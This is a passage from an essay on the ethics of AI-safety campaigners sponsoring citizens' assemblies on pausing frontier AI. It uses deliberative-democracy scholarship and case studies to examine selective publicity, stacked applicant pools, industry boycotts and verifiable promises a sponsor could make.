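PauseAI UK might also hesitate because it values its name, which commits it to a demand it might otherwise be tempted to water down. If it campaigned mainly for citizens to decide, new supporters might reasonably wonder whether it still wanted a pause. It could leave that campaign to Pull the Plug and concentrate on sending a good witness, which would cost much less than £100,000 and let it keep its message.

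## Is it honest to sponsor a deliberation one hopes will agree?

People would distrust an assembly that a safety group had paid for, but that distrust could be unfair. The sponsor's honesty depends on whether it merely hopes for a particular verdict, expects it, or arranges it.

Hoping for a particular result is not dishonest by itself. Someone who takes a dispute to court hopes to win, and this isn't dishonest because the judge can still rule against her. Few people would pay for an assembly on AI without having a view about AI, so forbidding such hopes would exclude most sponsors.

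Expecting an assembly to agree is nearly as innocent as hoping it will, but it can influence which assemblies take place. A group that commissions assemblies only on questions where it already leads in the polls could run each one fairly and still give a misleading picture of public opinion overall.

Arranging a verdict is capture, and it is dishonest because the sponsor presents its own answer as the members' judgement. A sponsor can arrange a verdict by leaving a known fault in the design uncorrected. *Deliberation Before the Revolution* (Fung 2005) describes a 1990 consultation in Oregon, in which 1,003 residents attended 46 community meetings about which treatments a public health plan for poor people should cover. About 70% of them worked in health care or mental health, and only 9.4% had no medical insurance. Fung thinks the organisers almost certainly didn't foresee this, though they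 could have. But a sponsor who copied the design today would know who was likely to attend.

### A funder that publicises only good news

Suppose an AI safety funder pays an independent operator to hold an assembly on pausing frontier development. The lottery is fair, both sides choose witnesses, and the members write their own report. The funder has privately decided to run a national publicity campaign if the members back a pause, but to post the report online and never mention it again if they reject one.

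A favourable verdict from this assembly would be genuine, and it would be just as good evidence as if the funder had promised to publicise every result. Suppose an assembly would back a pause 80% of the time if most informed people support one, and 40% of the time if they don't. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of majority support from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%, after hearing of a favourable vote. The funder's secret plan doesn't change this calculation, because it only affects what happens after an unfavourable vote.

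If members vote no and the funder hides the result, it is dishonest to keep making claims about informed opinion that it has evidence against. Hiding the result also wrongs the members, who gave their time to answer a public question, not to promote a campaign. An average assembly has 85 people meeting for nine days, for a total of 765 days of their time. Witnesses who argued against a pause have a complaint too, because their presence made the assembly look fair but the funder would never have publicised a win for their side.

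The problem gets worse if the funder can quietly hold as many as three assemblies and stop when one backs a pause. At least one will do so 99% of the time if most informed people support a pause, and 78% of the time if they don't. A favourable verdict should then raise the probability that most informed people support a pause from 50% to only 56%, but a listener who thinks there was just one assembly will raise it to 67%.

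Campaigners have no duty to advertise their defeats, so the funder may spend its campaign budget on results it likes, provided the operator announces every result in the same way and the funder admits the defeat whenever it makes claims about informed opinion. Hiding a defeat is different from not advertising it. Fung considers it a serious violation to profess a commitment to deliberation but refuse to abide by its decisions, and he would let others respond with public pressure, for example by releasing the proceedings of a closed committee. An AI company would therefore have a good defence for leaking a report that the funder had buried.

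### Why activists distrust deliberation

Some activists would find this standard too demanding for people opposing some of the world's richest companies. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young set out their reasons in a 2001 essay, written as an imagined debate between an activist and a supporter of deliberation. The table follows the essay's Portuguese translation, *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (Young, 2014), and adds possible equivalents for AI.

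| Activist's objection | Young's example | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people deliberate behind closed doors | The World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle | Companies agreeing safety thresholds in private |
| Open processes still favour people with money, time and connections | Oregon's health consultation | A forum that people with long working hours cannot attend |
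| The agenda takes unjust arrangements for granted | A welfare board that can decide where offices go but not how many there are | A forum on how AI agents should behave, but not on whether to build stronger ones |
| Everybody reasons from the same unexamined assumptions | Climate debates that assume every family will have a car | A panel that hears AI progress is inevitable |

Young thinks a supporter of deliberation can answer the first two objections fairly easily. She can join the protest outside a closed meeting and press organisers to include the people they have left out. But Young finds no satisfactory answer to the objection about agendas, as long as deliberation stays within institutions that restrict the options. In her example, anti-poverty campaigners refuse to sit on the welfare board because the law has already fixed its budget and the rules on who can get help. They would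 rather press the state legislature to change the law.

A safety group could honestly refuse to take part in one of Meta's forums on the same grounds and say openly that it was protesting the question.

Young's argument is much less help to a safety group that sponsors its own assembly, because the group would then be the powerful party: it would have the money and might choose the question. A member worried about her call-centre job may see little difference between a rich donor who wants her to discuss extinction and a rich company that wants her to discuss chatbots. The activist's reasons for distrust would apply to the donor as well.

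Young says of deliberation and activism that we should "affirm them both while recognizing the tension between them" (quoted in Drake 2007, *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*). Robertson (2001, *Why Can't We Have It All?*) thinks the two are easier to combine than Young suggests. Her example is Carol Moseley Braun, then the only Black US senator, who opposed renewing a patent on an insignia that included the Confederate flag. Moseley Braun argued that the Senate should not endorse a racist symbol, and threatened to filibuster. The renewal had passed a test vote, but it failed after a three-hour debate.

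Robertson admits that nobody can be sure whether she changed the senators' minds or only their votes. But everyone in the chamber knew which side she was on, so she could threaten and persuade in the same speech without deceiving anybody, which a sponsor posing as a neutral convenor cannot do.

### How much pressure is fair?

Fung gives a believer in deliberation more definite rules. He rejects the view that she must rely on persuasion even when nobody else will, which he compares to "unilateral political disarmament". He also rejects the view that anything goes until society is fair. His alternative resembles the ethics of civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it openly and for good reason. It has four principles:

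- **Fidelity:** She stays committed to deliberation despite its faults, and accepts some bad decisions as its price.
- **Charity:** She assumes that opponents will deliberate in good faith until they show otherwise.
- **Exhaustion:** She makes reasonable efforts to persuade before she turns to pressure.
- **Proportionality:** She uses more pressure only as her opponents' refusal to deliberate becomes more serious.

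Fung's main example is a sit-in at Harvard. In 1999 the university appointed a committee of administrators and professors to study the pay of its poorest workers. The committee concluded that Harvard was already generous. In 2001 students and workers occupied the administrative offices for 21 days. Harvard then appointed a second committee, which included students and union members as well as professors and administrators. It found that pay and contracting practices for lower-paid workers fell short, and recommended raising the minimum hourly wage from $10.83 to $11.30.

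The protesters mainly wanted higher pay rather than better deliberation, but their pressure produced a fairer committee that remained free to disagree with them. By the same reasoning, PauseAI could march to make a government hold an assembly or a company send a witness.

Fung accepts that some opponents are so hostile or powerful that nobody can bring them to deliberate fairly. An activist may then use ordinary political tactics, including hard bargaining and confrontational protest, though Fung says there is nothing distinctively deliberative about this. An advocate who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, and finds that the companies will not listen, could therefore fund an aggressive lobbying campaign. But she could not rig an assembly to favour a pause and still claim to respect deliberation, even if the danger seemed to make that proportionate. She would also be deceiving the assembly's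 members, who are not the opponents who refused to listen.

A stricter consequentialist would answer that a small deception is worth it if it helps prevent everyone's death. The arithmetic is hard to refute, but the argument depends on the deception working and staying secret. An assembly involves dozens of members, staff and witnesses, any of whom could expose the deception. The scandal would discredit honest assemblies and probably honest warnings about AI.

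### When the other side walks out

An honest sponsor can still end up with only one side willing to speak. *Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks, 2002) describes how this happened in New South Wales, Australia. In late 2000 the environment minister commissioned an independent review of whether shoppers should pay a refundable deposit on drinks containers. The review included a citizens' jury. Environmental groups and local councils supported deposits, and the drinks and packaging industries opposed them.

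The organisers met the interest groups four times and changed parts of the process to address their concerns. Industry groups still argued that the jury was biased and that it was pointless because their market surveys already measured public opinion. They lobbied the premier and the environment minister, who stood by the review. The industry groups withdrew a week before the jury met.

The organisers then stopped the other groups from speaking, to keep the evidence balanced. Government officials and academics presented the arguments instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they couldn't question the groups directly. Hendriks nevertheless calls the jury a success. She managed the review's social research, so she is partly judging her own project. The industry might also have described its withdrawal differently.

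By leaving, the industry also silenced its opponents. An AI company could try the same tactic against an assembly that safety advocates had paid for. If the organisers followed the Australian rule, the advocates' own witnesses could not address it. The honest response would be to accept this and let academics present both cases. Alternatively, the organisers could announce beforehand that if one side boycotted, the other side's witnesses could still speak, as long as somebody competent presented the absent side's arguments.

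Companies will sometimes take part in an assembly. *When the forum meets interest politics* (Hendriks, 2006) examines four cases in which interest groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruption. The groups were most likely to support a citizens' forum when they could gain from making their case to the public. An AI company that had just lost public trust, as OpenAI may have after the attack on Hugging Face, might be in that position.

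Joining a deliberation for advantage is not dishonest either. A review of *The Politics of Public Deliberation* describes Hendriks's ideal participants as "strategic deliberators", advocates who provisionally follow the rules of deliberation because it serves their aims. Assembly members can learn from a self-interested witness as long as they know her interest and can question her.

In *Can the market help the forum?*, Hendriks and Carson describe a growing market in which governments and advocacy groups buy deliberation from firms that design, facilitate and evaluate it. A firm that wants another contract also has some reason to avoid disappointing its client, even if the client never asks for a favour. A safety group should therefore not let the same firm both run its assembly and judge whether it was fair.

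### Rules for advocates

The advocate who warned in February 2025 that AI assemblies might barely cover safety also said that other advocates with a conflict of interest should not become members, or should at least declare the conflict. Advocates should not flood an assembly with applications, or try to make every discussion about safety when an assembly on AI has other subjects to cover. Speakers should not present one theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe as definitive.

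These are good rules, but the advocate also suggested that well-read people concerned about safety might consider volunteering as members. That would be fair if each person applied independently, but not if a group coordinated the applications. If 50 extra supporters of a pause had joined the 1,000 or so applicants for the 85 places in Assemble's trial House of the People, a simple lottery would have given them about four seats. Matching members by age, sex and region would not have removed them, because supporters can be of any age and live anywhere.

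Four members can influence small-group discussions and suggest witnesses, even though they cannot outvote 81. Inviting people at random from the whole population prevents most of this, because a campaign can't add its supporters to the list. A sponsor that uses open applications should at least ask applicants about their links to campaign groups and AI companies.

The advocate's main proposal was to educate the public beforehand, so that some future assembly members would already understand the risks. Donors would pay for documentaries and videos in several languages. Scientists would appear on television and popular YouTube channels, so that members who wanted an expert on safety would think of them. All of this would be done openly, and video makers who learned that an assembly was the motive could include other concerns.

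Most of this is ordinary persuasion. AI companies advertise to the same public, and anyone who sees a documentary can look for a rebuttal. It is also an inefficient way to influence an assembly. If 5% of adults watched a film, only about five members of a 100-person assembly would have seen it, so the film would have to be worth making for other reasons.

Campaigning becomes less fair as the audience narrows. A safety group that advertised only in the areas where organisers were about to send invitations would be trying to influence members before they heard the other side. Privately sending members a video after the draw would be like writing to jurors during a trial. A member may ask to hear from a scientist she has seen on television, but a campaigner should not coach her to request a friendly one, since the request would then look like the assembly's own idea.

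A sponsor has a stricter duty here than other campaigners because it knows the timetable and is paying to find out what people think after hearing balanced evidence. If it also paid for a large one-sided campaign just before the first meeting, it would undermine the result. It could instead finish its campaign before announcing the assembly, or disclose the campaign and ask members at the start whether they had seen it.

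### After the vote

Sponsors are tempted to claim too much when an assembly agrees with them. Cristina Lafont doubts that other citizens should defer to an assembly. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that letting mini-publics make binding decisions would reduce democratic legitimacy, but that other political uses of them could increase it. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, prefers uses that encourage the wider public to take part. On this view, activists may use an assembly's report to challenge a policy, but not as a substitute for everyone else's judgement. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a discussion of her book of that name, notes that some activists see assemblies as a way to advance an ambitious agenda, which she strongly opposes.

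Lafont's reason is that people who impose a rule on others owe them a justification, even if they are sure they are right. In her example, a mother who forbids her son to text while driving has the facts on her side, but she should still answer his objections so that he can accept the rule for himself. A safety group with a favourable verdict would have the same duty to people who did not take part. It could honestly tell them that 70 of 100 people chosen by lottery backed a pause after hearing both sides, and explain why, but it could not claim that the public had decided.

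If an assembly disagrees with its sponsor, a harder question is whether the sponsor should change its mind. In one online discussion, a participant imagined Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risks, letting a citizens' assembly allocate that spending. The participant argued that if the funder's reasoning was strong enough to support such unusual conclusions, it should be able to convince a random group of people. If it couldn't, the participant doubted that the people would be to blame, and suggested that the fault might lie in how they were selected, how the funder explained itself, or the reasoning itself.

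Another participant replied that the typical person worldwide is strongly religious and probably nationalist, and that an assembly would spend less on reducing the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. The first participant saw no connection between most of these traits and a person's judgement of which risks are severe. They also pointed out that nobody can judge an assembly's success by how closely it matches the funder's existing choices, since it is supposed to test those choices.

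Citizens can err, particularly about a danger with no precedent, but their verdict is still evidence. Suppose a fair assembly would back a pause 60% of the time if the case for a pause is sound, and 30% of the time if it isn't. A sponsor who was 80% confident in the case should become 89% confident after a yes and 70% confident after a no. It can keep campaigning at 70%, but it cannot count a yes as confirmation while dismissing a no as the citizens' ignorance.

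The sponsor's next step should depend on why the members said no. If they doubted that AI could escape human control, the sponsor can look for better evidence or a clearer explanation. If they believed the danger was real but accepted it for the sake of new medicines, more evidence about the danger may not change their minds, and the sponsor should respond to their view of the benefits. It may still argue that members had no right to accept that risk on behalf of children and people in other countries.

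A safety group may keep campaigning after an advisory assembly decides against it, just as ministers may reject the assembly's advice. But if the group demanded a binding assembly and told ministers to carry out whatever the members decided, it breaks its word by lobbying them to ignore the decision. It could still fairly object to a serious fault in the process, such as false evidence, but not to a feature it had accepted before the vote.

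### Promises an outsider could check

No one can verify a sponsor's private intentions, so a sponsor should make promises that its opponents can check. It would have to publish each promise below before recruitment begins.

| Promise | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Announce the assembly, its exact question and its budget | Compare the dated announcement with the final report |
| Name every major donor, with any financial interest in AI | Compare the list with the accounts and company records |
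| Pay the full cost in advance, with no right to cancel because of the likely result | Read the published contract |
| Let the operator release the members' report and every vote on a fixed date, without the sponsor's approval | See whether it appears on that date |
| Send the same announcement to the same journalists whatever the verdict | Compare two draft press releases, one for yes and one for no, published before the first meeting |
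| List every other deliberation on AI the sponsor has funded, including any it abandoned | Ask operators whether any are missing |
| Keep staff and organised supporters out of the applicant pool, and do not contact members privately | Ask members in an independent survey afterwards |
| Answer the members' reasons in writing within 60 days if they reject a pause | Read the reply |

Most of these promises are easy to keep. Publishing the press release for a no vote in advance is probably the most revealing, because the sponsor has to decide how to describe defeat while it still expects to win. Naming donors may be the most difficult. Pull the Plug's anonymous backer may have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a job. But if the backer's money helped pay for the British campaigners' assembly on AI, readers of its report would need to know who the backer was and what they stood to gain.
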